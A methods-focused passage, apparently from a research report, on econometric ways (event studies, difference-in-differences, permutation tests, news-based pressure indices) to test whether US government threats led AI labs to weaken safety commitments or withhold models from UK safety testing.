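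The fall could still be due to chance. If the company's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, the two-day total has a standard deviation of 2.1% (1.5 × √2). The fall is then 1.65 standard deviations, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require. Even a large abnormal return only describes how the price moved against a benchmark. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out that treating it as the effect of the event requires further assumptions. The most obvious is that no other news moved the shares on those days.

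The economist Raymond Fisman applied the method to politics in 2001 to measure how much Indonesian companies gained from their ties to President Suharto. Comparing the profits of connected and unconnected companies would not have isolated that gain, because a talented businessman might be good at both making money and making friends in government. So Fisman looked at how share prices responded to rumours about Suharto's health in the mid-1990s. Each time investors thought the president might be dying, shares in well-connected companies fell further than shares in companies with weaker ties.

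A rumour only makes a death more likely, so these falls understated what the connections were worth. Investment bankers in Jakarta told Fisman that the whole market would drop by about 20% if Suharto died suddenly. He scaled up the gap to a shock of that size and estimated that the connections accounted for about 23% of the value of the most closely tied companies. Fisman and colleagues later used the same approach on American companies with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney and estimated the value of those ties at about zero.

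The Indonesian study is convincing largely because Suharto's health had nothing to do with what any company had done that week. Hegseth, by contrast, threatened Anthropic because of the restrictions it was defending, so a lab that attracts a threat probably differs from other labs in ways that also affect how it revises its policies.

### What investors could reveal about a threat to a lab

A share-price study of the Pentagon dispute would estimate how much investors expected the pressure to cost. This is useful because a threat that doesn't worry investors is less likely to worry executives. The study wouldn't show whether any lab changed a commitment.

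Prices also reflect investors' guesses about how a lab will respond. Suppose a threatened lab's shares fall by 3%. Investors may see a 10% chance that the lab will refuse and lose 30% of its value, or a 60% chance that it will refuse and lose 5%. Both produce the same fall, but in the first case investors think the lab is much more likely to give in. If the price hardly moves, it could mean that investors think the threat is empty or that they expect the lab to yield at once.

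Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in February 2026. Listed companies that own part of Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, are too large for a threat to Anthropic to show in their share prices. If an investor worth $3 trillion owns a tenth of a lab worth $400 billion, and a threat destroys a quarter of the lab's value, the investor loses $10 billion, or a third of one per cent of its own value. Large technology shares often move more than that on a day without news.

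The timing also meant that a researcher could not separate the fear of being punished from the prospect of winning a punished rival's business. Trump's order came on a Friday, thirteen minutes before the US stock markets closed, and the designation and OpenAI's deal followed that evening. By Monday morning, investors were reacting to all three, plus a weekend of other news.

### From share prices to policy text

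The same design can measure weakened commitments instead of daily returns. The researcher counts how many commitments each lab weakened each month, using a coding scheme like Zhu's. The expected value is the number the lab would have weakened without the threat.

A lab's past revisions are a poor guide to how many commitments it would have weakened without a threat, because labs revise in bursts. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments on one day in February 2026, after nine months without a new version. That averages about six a month, but no month had a total near six. Event studies of share prices get a new observation every trading day, while a safety framework may provide only one a year.

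Difference-in-differences improves on this by using other labs to estimate what would have happened anyway. The researcher takes the change in a group that faced the threat and subtracts the change in a group that did not:

effect = (threatened after − threatened before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Each term is an average number of weakened commitments per lab per month. In an invented example, the average rises from 1.0 to 4.0 for threatened labs and from 0.5 to 1.5 for the others. The increases are 3.0 and 1.0, so the estimated effect is 2.0 extra weakened commitments per lab per month. The subtraction removes permanent differences between labs, such as a habit of rewriting everything, and any trend that affects all of them equally.

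### What the comparison assumes

The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the threat. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and nobody can observe directly whether it holds. Researchers usually check whether the groups changed at similar rates before the threat, but there is little data for checking this with labs. Anthropic accounts for eight of the nineteen labelled revisions in Zhu's archive, and five of the twelve developers have never published a second version.

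An event study also requires that labs did not react before the chosen date. In the Pentagon dispute, they had warning by 9 January, when Hegseth issued his memorandum. If a lab softened its rules in January, a study that uses 27 February as the event date would put the change in the "before" period and underestimate the effect. Leaving out the weeks between the two dates would help, but the study would lose some data.

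A third assumption is that nothing else affected the two groups differently at the same time. California's SB 53, for instance, came into force weeks before the ultimatum and binds only large developers, several of which also sell to the Pentagon. One remedy is to compare topics as well as labs. The researcher calculates the difference-in-differences for clauses on surveillance and weapons, calculates it again for clauses on unrelated subjects such as spam, and subtracts the second from the first. The subtraction removes the effect of a new law only if the law affected both kinds of clause equally.

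The most serious problem is the assumption that the threat did not affect the comparison group. A public punishment is meant to deter the labs that escaped it. If Anthropic is the threatened lab and all the others are the comparison group, a threat that deters the others will bias the estimate. Suppose Anthropic refuses to yield and keeps weakening one commitment a month, as before, while its frightened rivals each go from one to four. The formula gives (1 − 1) − (4 − 1) = −3. Taken at face value, this means that the threat led Anthropic to weaken three fewer commitments a month, when it actually led each rival to weaken three more.

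If the study excludes Anthropic, its rivals that are exposed to political pressure become the threatened group, and the comparison group has to be labs with less to lose from displeasing the US government.

### Foreign labs as the comparison group

Zhu's archive includes three developers based outside the United States: Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea. The table compares them with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose companies received Pentagon awards alongside Anthropic in July 2025. It counts every commitment that a lab weakened, removed or relocated in the twelve months through February 2026 and in the following six months.

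| Lab | March 2025 to February 2026 | Per month | March to August 2026 | Per month | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 2.50 | 0 | 0.00 | −2.50 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 | 1.42 | 6 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| xAI | 18 | 1.50 | 24 | 4.00 | +2.50 |
| **Average, Pentagon vendors** | | **1.81** | | **1.67** | **−0.14** |
| Cohere | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| G42 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
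| Naver | 0 | 0.00 | 11 | 1.83 | +1.83 |
| **Average, foreign labs** | | **0.00** | | **0.61** | **+0.61** |

The estimate is −0.14 − 0.61 = −0.75. Taken at face value, it would mean that the Pentagon's vendors weakened fewer commitments after the threat, relative to the foreign labs.

The estimate is unreliable. The foreign trend consists of one revision, which Naver published on 7 July. If the study had ended on 30 June, the foreign average would have stayed at zero, the vendors' average would have risen to 2.50, and the estimate would have been +0.69. The vendors' average is no more reliable, because it combines a large fall at OpenAI with an equally large rise at xAI.

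A fair test would in any case need the same counts for usage policies and contracts, where labs mostly deal with surveillance and weapons.

Foreign labs are also a flawed comparison in ways that better data would not fix. Cohere and G42 have never revised their frameworks, so they cannot show what the other labs would have done without the threat. The US government can also put pressure on foreign labs. They may depend on American chips, which need export licences, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful American models. A foreign company hoping for access has a reason not to annoy the White House. Still, the foreign labs had no Pentagon contract to lose, so they are a better comparison than Microsoft or Amazon, which do a great deal of business with the US government.

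### What a dozen labs can prove

Standard significance tests rely on having many independent observations, so a permutation test is better suited to a sample of a dozen labs. The researcher calculates the effect for the lab that faced the threat, then repeats the calculation for each of the other labs as if it had been the one threatened. The p-value is the share of all these effects, including the threatened lab's, that are at least as large as the threatened lab's.

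With one threatened lab among twelve, the test has only twelve results to rank. Even if the threatened lab changed more than any other, the p-value is 1/12, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Coding more clauses or adding more months cannot lower this minimum, because it depends on the number of labs.

The smallest possible p-value falls as more labs are threatened. If two of the twelve labs are threatened, there are 66 possible pairs, so the minimum is 1.5%. If three are threatened, there are 220 possible groups, and the minimum is below 0.5%. These figures apply when the researcher has predicted the direction of the effect in advance.

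The six labs in the table above can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. In 16 of them, the gap between the groups is at least 0.75 in either direction, which gives a p-value of 80%. The estimate is therefore well within the range that random grouping would produce.

Zhu ran a test of this kind on the small gap between prose and itemised accounts of a revision. The three prose accounts and five lists could be grouped in 56 ways, and 13% of those groupings produced a gap at least as large as the real one. A test that treated all 392 changes as independent gave 10%, which slightly overstates the evidence.

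Permutation tests assume that each lab was equally likely to be threatened. But Hegseth did not pick Anthropic at random, and Anthropic also revises its framework more often than any other lab. In many months it would show the largest change of the twelve even without a threat. A p-value of 1/12 might therefore reflect only how often Anthropic revises its framework.

### Some lab is nearly always revising

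A political event would often fall within a month of a lab's policy change by chance, although people who notice the timing often suspect a connection. According to the version dates in Zhu's archive, the developers published 18 labelled revisions between 1 January 2025 and 31 August 2026, a period of 608 days. Of those days, 505 (83%) were within 30 days of a revision, before or after.

| For a day chosen at random in that period | Chance |
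|---|---|
| Some lab revised its framework within 30 days before or after | 83% |
| Some lab other than Anthropic did so | 75% |
| Anthropic did so | 49% |
| Some lab revised its framework in the following 30 days | 65% |
| Some lab revised its framework within 7 days before or after | 38% |

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer for the first row. If 18 revisions fell independently and at random, the chance that at least one landed within 30 days of a given date would be 1 − (1 − 61/608)¹⁸, or 85%.

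So finding that some lab changed its framework within a month of a threat is almost no evidence that the threat caused the change. Knowing that the change weakened a commitment adds little, because most changes to existing commitments do. The timing is informative only if the researcher named the lab, the clause and the direction of the change beforehand. These figures also cover only safety frameworks. Including usage policies, model documentation and blog posts would bring the chance of a match closer to certainty.

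To turn this reasoning into a test, the researcher applies the same calculation to placebo dates, when no official made a threat. If *m* of *n* placebo dates give a result at least as large as the real date does, the p-value is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Marthews and Tucker used a placebo date when they analyzed their data as if the Snowden leaks had happened in June 2012, and they found no effect.

The archive contains 608 possible dates, but neighbouring ones share almost all their data. Only about ten separate 60-day windows fit into the period, so the smallest credible p-value is about 1/11, or 9%. Dates free of pressure are also hard to find. The Trump administration was dismantling its predecessor's AI policy in early 2025, and a lab that revised its documents then may have been responding to that.

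### Choosing the date

*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns of an event. That works for shares because investors can respond within minutes. A lab has to draft a new policy, argue about it, get approval and publish it, so the text may appear months after the decision. The lab may also have heard the threat in private well before the press did.

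The result can depend on which date is chosen for the threat. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation on 27 February 2026, and no developer in the archive published a new version of its framework in the next 30 days. But he signed the written determination on 3 March, and a 30-day window counted from then includes Anthropic's version 3.1, published on the last day, 2 April. Extending the window to 60 days adds new versions from Meta and Google DeepMind. Both companies strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened, which is unusual in Zhu's data and contrary to the prediction of a chilling effect, though this evidence covers only safety frameworks.

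It is therefore better to estimate a separate effect for each month around the threat than a single effect for everything after it:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + Σ *d*ₖ*D*ᵢₜₖ + error

*Y*ᵢₜ is the number of commitments that lab *i* weakened in month *t*. *a*ᵢ accounts for the lab's usual rate, and *b*ₜ for anything that affected every lab that month. *D*ᵢₜₖ equals 1 if the lab was exposed to the threat and month *t* came *k* months after it, and 0 otherwise, so *d*ₖ is the effect *k* months after the threat. Negative values of *k* are months before the threat, and *k* = −1 is usually left out as the baseline. The estimates for the other months before the threat should be close to zero. If they are not, the labs were already following different trends or had advance warning.

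A slow organisation would respond after four or six months, which a 30-day window would miss. But estimating a dozen monthly effects from a dozen labs leaves very little data for each, and a researcher who looks at all of them will probably find one that seems large. The researcher therefore needs to name the months that matter in advance. Drafts, approval dates and file histories can reduce the guesswork by showing whether the lab decided before the threat.

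### The British testing episode

In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked labs to change a safety practice, and reportedly withdrew the request within weeks. This makes it a more promising case for an event study than most threats, which have no clear end.

The practice was testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023 that examines advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Leading labs had voluntarily given it access to their models before release. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with the institute and its American counterpart in October 2025.

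On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners.

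On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) made the weaker claim that developers could now share models without getting into trouble with the administration. A researcher would need to establish whether the institute had regained access or developers had only been permitted to share.

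If a lab stops giving access when the request begins and resumes when the request ends, most rival explanations become implausible. A company that had lost interest in British testing, or had decided that it took too long, would have no reason to change its mind in the week of the reversal. Narayan's lobbying, which reportedly caused the reversal, was between governments, so it probably did not coincide with a change in what the labs wanted, unless they were lobbying too.

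It is much less clear when the request began than when it ended. On 9 September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model the week before without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so. That was about three weeks before the press learned of any request. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week.

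| Model and release date | Did the institute test it? | Was the request in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, early September | No | Possibly, in private |
| OpenAI's Astra, 3 September | Yes | Possibly, in private |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 22 September | Reportedly no | Probably; Politico reported it two days later |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September | Unclear | Probably |
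| Any model after 11 October | To be coded | Reportedly withdrawn |

The release dates for 22 September come from Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Press reports contain little about OpenAI's conduct. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

Butcher attributes the withholding of Mythos 5.1 to the White House's intervention, which would mean the intervention began by early September. The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If the policy covered every model, it is odd that the institute tested Astra. The government may have finished its own review of Astra in time, or may have approached only Anthropic at first. Anthropic may also have withheld Mythos 5.1 for reasons specific to that model, which it designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences and offered only to selected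 American organisations.

The pressure may have begun even earlier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, noted that the June 2026 executive order already provided for a voluntary preview for the US government ahead of any other trusted partner. The export controls on Anthropic followed ten days later, so neither company needed an explicit threat in September to imagine the possible consequences of refusing.

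OpenAI is therefore the more informative case. The institute tested its model in early September. If OpenAI then held back Sol and Luna, and gave the institute its next models after the reversal, the sequence would be hard to explain without the request. Anthropic's record has no clear "before" period, because outsiders don't know whether Mythos 5.1 belongs in it.

More launches would strengthen the inference. Suppose the two companies released ten models over the year, three of them while the request was in effect, and the institute missed only those three. There are 120 ways to choose three models from ten, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 1/120, or 0.8%. If the institute also missed one earlier model, as it did with Mythos 5.1, four of the 120 choices would contain only missed models, and the p-value would rise to 3.3%. Both figures are somewhat too small, because a company that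 withholds two models in the same month has probably made a single decision about both.

A yes-or-no outcome may also be too crude. The White House asked for the first look, so the institute might have received some models late rather than not at all. Researchers could measure the delay by counting the days between the institute's first access and the public release. They should also record how much access it got, since a week with the finished product is less useful than a month with the safeguards switched off. It would help to check whether Anthropic also cut private evaluators' time in September. If it did, a rushed launch would explain the gap in the British institute's access better than a government request would.

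A comparison of policy texts would probably have missed the episode, because access to the institute was voluntary and labs had promised little about it. OpenAI's framework once included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". In April 2025 the company replaced that commitment with a clause that left outside testing to its own discretion. Zhu found that the change was not listed among the twelve items in the framework's changelog. By September 2026 OpenAI could turn the British testers away without breaking or rewriting the framework.

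If access did not return after 11 October, the result would be ambiguous, because the labs might still fear the administration or might have found that they had no trouble releasing models without giving the British access. If access did return, that would show that a direct White House request can suspend a safety practice, but it would reveal little about labs that nobody had approached.

Ordinary records could supply much of the missing information. The documents that labs publish with each model often name the outside testers, and the institute could list the models it received and when. The dates of the US reviews would show whether the British were waiting for those reviews to finish. The most valuable detail would be the date each company first received the request, because without it a researcher cannot tell whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the government had asked or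 because the company expected to be asked.

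## Indices of political uncertainty and of each lab's exposure

Event studies are poorly suited to much of the pressure on AI labs because it can't be tied to a specific date. The Pentagon had months to put its "any lawful use" clause into contracts, and the GSA's clause was only a draft, so neither took effect for every vendor on a single day. If a lab's executives grow slightly more cautious every month, each month will differ little from the one before, and a before-and-after comparison may miss the change.

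An index gives each month a score, so researchers can test whether labs weaken more commitments after months of high pressure, and whether the labs with the most to lose react most. But researchers build these indices from newspapers or company transcripts, so the scores measure how much people talk about a threat rather than the threat itself.

### Counting newspaper articles

The best-known index of this kind is the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index, which Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built from ten large US newspapers. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three groups:

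- **Economy:** "economic" or "economy".
- **Uncertainty:** "uncertain" or "uncertainty".
- **Policy:** "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House".

The calculation then takes four steps.

1. For each newspaper, divide the month's qualifying articles by all the articles it published that month. Call this share *X*ₙₜ, for newspaper *n* in month *t*.
2. Divide the share by *σ*ₙ, the standard deviation of that newspaper's monthly shares from 1985 to 2009. Otherwise the papers with the most erratic coverage would dominate.
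3. Average the results across the ten newspapers to get *Z*ₜ.
4. Rescale so that the average for 1985 to 2009 is 100. If *M* is the mean of *Z*ₜ over those years, the index is 100 × *Z*ₜ / *M*.

FRED's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* rose from 290 in December 2025 to 387 in January 2026. The memorandum Hegseth issued that January is very unlikely to explain the rise, because it set one department's rule for buying AI services, while the index tracks news about the whole economy. A study of labs therefore needs a narrower index.

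To choose the policy terms, Baker and colleagues had student teams with a 65-page manual read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012 and note the policy words in every passage about policy uncertainty. This produced 15 common terms for the modern period. The economists tried about 32,000 combinations of them and kept the one with the lowest sum of false positive and false negative rates. An index built from the students' judgements correlated with the computer's version at 0.86 in quarterly data and 0.93 in annual data going back to 1900. The computer's errors were also unrelated to economic growth. If the errors had grown in recessions, uncertainty would have looked more harmful than it was.

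The readers saw only articles that contained economy and uncertainty terms, so the audit can't show how many relevant articles were missed by requiring those terms.

Baker and colleagues used federal contract records to work out what share of each industry's revenue came from the government, which was 78% for makers of guided missiles and space vehicles. They then tested whether companies in more exposed industries reacted more strongly when the index rose. For a company that sold a quarter of its output to the government, the rise in the index between 2006 and 2012 implied a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate. It also implied a fall of 4.6 points in annual employment growth, which averaged 3.4%. Sales did not fall significantly. These results fit the theory that uncertain companies put off decisions that are expensive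 to reverse, such as hiring, while carrying on with their existing business.

The comparison controls for anything that affected all companies equally in a given period. It can't rule out every other reason government suppliers might have cut back, and Baker and colleagues say only that the results suggest a causal effect.

### Political risk, company by company

The EPU index is the same for every company in a country. *Firm-Level Political Risk* (Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, 2019) scores each company separately, using transcripts of the quarterly calls in which executives present their results and answer analysts' questions. The sample contains 178,173 transcripts from 2002 to 2016, covering 7,357 companies listed in the United States.

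They let a computer find the political vocabulary. It extracted every two-word phrase from a politics textbook and from newspaper articles about domestic politics, then discarded the phrases that also appeared in an accounting textbook, business news or recordings of ordinary speech. Phrases such as "the constitution" and "public opinion" remained. The score for company *i* in quarter *t* is:

political risk = (1 / *B*ᵢₜ) × Σ (political × near × weight)

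*B*ᵢₜ is the number of two-word phrases in the call, and the sum runs over all of them. "Political" is 1 if the phrase is on the list and 0 otherwise. "Near" is 1 if a synonym for "risk" or "uncertainty" appears within ten words and 0 otherwise. The weight is the phrase's frequency in the political texts. If 15 of a call's 7,500 phrases are political and near a risk word, the score before weighting is 0.2%.

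Averaged across companies, the scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the EPU index. They also rise when politics involves a company directly. Companies that mentioned Trump together with Twitter or a tweet on their calls in the last quarter of 2016 scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher than in the quarter before.

Yet the average hides nearly everything. Hassan and colleagues broke down the variation in the scores as follows.

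| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Changes over time that all companies share | 0.81% |
| Lasting differences between sectors | 4.38% |
| Changes over time within a sector as a whole | 3.12% |
| Lasting differences between companies in one sector | 19.87% |
| Changes over time at individual companies | 71.82% |

The last two rows add up to almost 92%. Some of this is measurement error, since a transcript is a noisy record of a company's concerns. But random error would not explain why companies whose scores rose also cut their hiring and planned investment, even compared with others in their sector at the same time, and spent more on lobbying in the next quarter.

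This is a problem for anyone who wants to multiply a national index by a fixed measure of each lab's exposure. Hassan and colleagues tried that on their own data, and it accounted for less than 1% of the company-level variation. Political risk moves from one company to another, so researchers need to update their measures of each lab's exposure regularly. They still need to record threats against named labs separately.

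### Indices about AI

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), Reyes, an economist at King's College London, adapted the EPU method to build the AI Uncertainty Index. Reyes started with 34,187 articles that the news database Factiva had tagged as about AI. Reyes kept those that came from major American, British and European outlets and contained an AI term, an economic term such as "wage" or "productivity", and an uncertainty term such as "risk" or "unpredictable". Reyes then followed the remaining steps of Baker and colleagues' method, using 2016 to 2022 as the base period.

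The index jumped in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, in October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Its correlation with the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index is only 0.2, so the two mostly measure different things. But only one of those three jumps came from government policy. The index also gives an article about chatbots replacing accountants the same weight as one about a threat to a lab. The published series ends in April 2025, before the Pentagon dispute.

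In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen (2026) used a topic model, which groups articles by the words they share, to sort 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks into themes. Shen then matched the themes to the categories of an existing list of AI risks. Of the four resulting series, only "Misinformation" was reliably related to share returns. Shen read the articles behind its peaks and found that most were about AI policy, including the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concluded that a rise in the series signalled clearer policy and less uncertainty.

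Reyes treats news of an executive order as uncertainty, while Shen treats it as clarity. Both readings are plausible, because an order can make clear what the government wants but not how it will enforce it. A pressure index has to avoid this ambiguity by specifying what an official demanded, in which direction, and the consequences for a lab that refused.

Keyword searches are bad at distinguishing a threat from its withdrawal, because "The Pentagon dropped its threat to ban the company" contains the same keywords as a report of the threat. Language models can take the whole sentence into account. In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) had an OpenAI model score about five million newspaper articles for geopolitical risk, and found fewer false positives than with keywords. *RAUI*, by Ghomi and Hurtado at Spain's central bank, presents a version designed for any topic. A search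 by meaning finds the relevant articles, and a language model rates the uncertainty in each. The instructions to the model matter a great deal. In *Beyond Keywords* (2026), they tell the model to check first for economic uncertainty and then for an explicit link to government policy, and to reject articles that pass only the first check.

### A pressure index for labs

An index of pressure on labs could combine the two approaches by using keywords to find candidate articles and then having people or a model judge them. The search might require one term from each of these groups.

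| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lab | Names of the labs and their models; "AI company" |
| Government | "Pentagon", "Department of War", "White House", "Commerce Department", "General Services Administration" |
| Consequence | "ban", "blacklist", "supply chain risk", "cancel", "export licence", "investigate" |
| Commitment | "usage policy", "safeguards", "guardrails", "red line", "safety testing" |

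The sources should include the defence and procurement press as well as national newspapers, which may not cover a draft contract clause. Official documents should form a separate series, because there are too few of them to average with thousands of articles and they don't depend on what editors find interesting.

Two people would then read a random sample of articles without knowing which labs had changed their policies. For each article, they would record which lab was involved, whether an official asked it to change a commitment, and whether a consequence depended on the lab's answer.

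Most of the sample should come from articles that the search rejected. Suppose 3,000 articles in a month mention an AI lab and the search selects 60. Readers find that 70% of the selected articles qualify, as do 1% of the rejected ones. The true count is then about 42 + 29 = 71, so the search has missed about two fifths of the qualifying articles. If the 1% comes from three articles in a sample of 300, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 6 to 85 missed articles.

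The index follows the EPU steps, except that the denominator is the number of articles about AI labs, so that a general boom in AI news does not raise the index. In a hypothetical month, one newspaper publishes 400 such articles, of which 24 (6%) qualify. Dividing this share by its standard deviation in the base period, 2%, gives a standardised share of 3.0. A second newspaper publishes 150, of which 6 (4%) qualify, and its standard deviation is 1%, so its standardised share is 4.0. The average of the two is 3.5. If the average in the base period was 1.4, the index is 100 × 3.5 / 1.4 = 250.

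### How exposed each lab is

The same news should put more pressure on a lab if the government could take more away from it. Federal revenue is the obvious measure of this exposure, but an award's ceiling is a poor guide to revenue. The four labs with Pentagon awards all had the same ceiling, which doesn't show how much each was paid or how much it needed the money. If a lab sells through a contractor, the payment records name the contractor rather than the lab.

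Export licences matter because the Commerce Department can stop a lab from exporting a model, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Cloud providers matter too, because labs rent much of their computing power from military contractors. Even a lab with no government customers could lose access to that computing power under a ban like the one Hegseth announced.

This table compares two invented labs. The researcher has to choose the weights, and should do so before looking at any policy changes.

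| | Weight | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from the federal government | 0.50 | 30% | 2% |
| Share of planned computing capacity awaiting a federal licence | 0.25 | 40% | 0% |
| Share of computing rented from large federal contractors | 0.25 | 80% | 40% |
| **Exposure** | | **0.45** | **0.11** |
| **Pressure score when the index is 250** | | **112.5** | **27.5** |

Lab A's exposure is (0.50 × 0.30) + (0.25 × 0.40) + (0.25 × 0.80) = 0.45, and its pressure score is 0.45 × 250 = 112.5. This is about four times Lab B's score. The ratio would be about 3.6 with equal weights and 15 with revenue alone. Lab A ranks higher in all three cases, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the weights, so researchers should check any result against several sets of them.

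The exposure figures should predate the study period. A lab that gives in may win contracts as a reward, and later figures would then make it look as if the lab gave in because it depended on the government. Baker and colleagues reduced this problem by using the average for each company's industry, but a dozen AI labs are too few for a useful average.

Company size may matter too. Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang (2026), in *Measuring the Cost of Regulation*, measured companies' regulatory exposure from their earnings calls and found that it was associated with slower growth and lower profits, though these associations were mostly weaker at larger companies. A threat to a tenth of revenue might therefore worry Google's executives less than a start-up's, which is a reason to include size in the regression as a separate variable.

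### From the index to weakened commitments

The pressure score can enter a regression much like the one for event studies:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *β* × *S*ᵢₜ + error

*Y*ᵢₜ, *a*ᵢ and *b*ₜ mean the same as before. *S*ᵢₜ is the lab's average pressure score over the previous six months, because labs need time to rewrite policies. *β* is the number of extra weakened commitments for each additional point of pressure.

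Suppose *β* is 0.02 and the index stays at 250 instead of 100 for six months. Lab A's score rises by 67.5 and Lab B's by 16.5, so the model predicts 1.35 extra weakened commitments a month at Lab A and 0.33 at Lab B. Because *b*ₜ absorbs changes common to all labs, the estimate of *β* depends only on the gap between the two labs, about one commitment a month. If pressure made every lab weaken its commitments equally, the estimate would be zero.

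A graded exposure score gives a permutation test more results to rank than a single threatened lab does. With one threatened lab out of twelve, there are only twelve possible results. If all twelve labs have different exposures, there are about 479 million ways to shuffle them, so the number of arrangements no longer limits the test. But shuffling assumes that any lab could have had any exposure. In practice, the labs with large federal contracts are also big companies with many products and lawyers, and they may revise their policies more in busy political years for reasons unrelated to political pressure. A similar *β* for clauses about spam or fraud would suggest this.

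### Four objections

An index that counts words like "uncertain" might miss coercion such as Hegseth's ultimatum, which was frightening because it was so definite. It would also miss some political fights. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the US government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and their index barely moved.

The pressure index avoids the problem by searching for articles that mention consequences, whether or not they also mention uncertainty. The EPU index, multiplied by each lab's exposure, can then go into the regression as a separate term. The two should have different effects, because a lab that is unsure what the government will do has a reason to postpone all revisions, whether they strengthen or weaken its commitments, while a lab under threat has a reason to make particular revisions soon. If exposed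 labs published fewer changes of every kind, uncertainty would be the better explanation.

**News coverage rises because a lab resists.** Anthropic's refusal made headlines for weeks, so a simple index of news coverage would be highest while the company was resisting. Researchers could mistake this for evidence that pressure makes labs firmer.

The best remedy is to calculate a separate index for each lab that leaves out every article naming it. If two thirds of the qualifying articles in the invented month named Lab A and the base figure stayed the same, Lab A's index would fall from 250 to about 83 and its score from 112.5 to 37.5. These figures far understate the pressure on Lab A, which is the lab under attack. The adjusted index measures only what a lab learns from how other labs are treated, so the lab directly targeted should be left out of this regression and covered in the coding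 of episodes instead.

Adjusting for the overall volume of news also helps. ESCoE's *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, from the British research centre that published Reyes' paper, describes regressing the AI Uncertainty Index on all coverage of AI and the economy, then using the residual as the measure of uncertainty. The same step would remove some of the excitement around a public quarrel, but probably some real pressure too.

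The hardest objection to answer is that private demands never reach the press. A newspaper index would have shown nothing unusual during the few months when Anthropic was making private concessions to the military.

Court records can fill in some of the gaps later. Researchers should keep two versions of the index, one with the information available at the time and one with everything disclosed since, because rival labs could react only to what was known at the time. Lobbying records are another source. Firms that lobby the US government, including privately held ones, must disclose how much they spend and on which topics. Hassan and colleagues found that when a company's risk on a topic rose by one standard deviation, its probability of lobbying on that topic in the next quarter rose by 11% relative to the average. If a lab suddenly started lobbying on defence procurement while newspapers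 were reporting little political pressure, a researcher would have reason to look for a demand made in private, though the lab might just want a contract.

A demand that a lab accepted immediately will not appear in either source. If officials approach the most dependent labs in private and threaten only the others in public, the index will be lowest for the labs on which pressure worked best. The regression could then show no effect even if pressure was very effective.

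Unlisted labs hold no earnings calls, so measures based on these calls can't cover Anthropic or OpenAI during the dispute. Google and Microsoft do hold them, but the calls also cover advertising, software and everything else they sell, which leaves less time for their AI policies.

Other texts can partly replace earnings calls. *Economic Surveillance using Corporate Text* (Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of analysis to patents and job postings, and a lab that advertises for several government-relations staff in one month may be worried about something. Executives' interviews and testimony to Congress would be closer to a call, since someone else asks the questions. Blog posts are less promising. When Hassan and colleagues applied their 2019 method to companies' annual reports, the results were weaker, probably because lawyers script those reports carefully.

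Even with good transcripts, a company's silence about political risk would be hard to interpret. Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, argued that regulatory uncertainty around AI increases companies' exposure to political risk. Yet Ongena, Akyildirim and Ozturk Danisman (2025), in *AI Employment and Political Risk Disclosures in Earnings Calls*, found that among 929 listed American companies, those with more AI staff were significantly less likely to talk about political risk. These companies may have faced less risk, or they may have preferred not to mention it. A researcher should therefore treat a low score based on a lab's own words as missing information, and judge the lab's exposure from its contracts, licences and suppliers.

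## Revealed preference: what labs do when a commitment becomes costly

Giving up a contract to keep a safety commitment can cost a lab a great deal, so the decision is better evidence of how much the lab values the commitment than an executive's praise for it, which costs nothing. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference.

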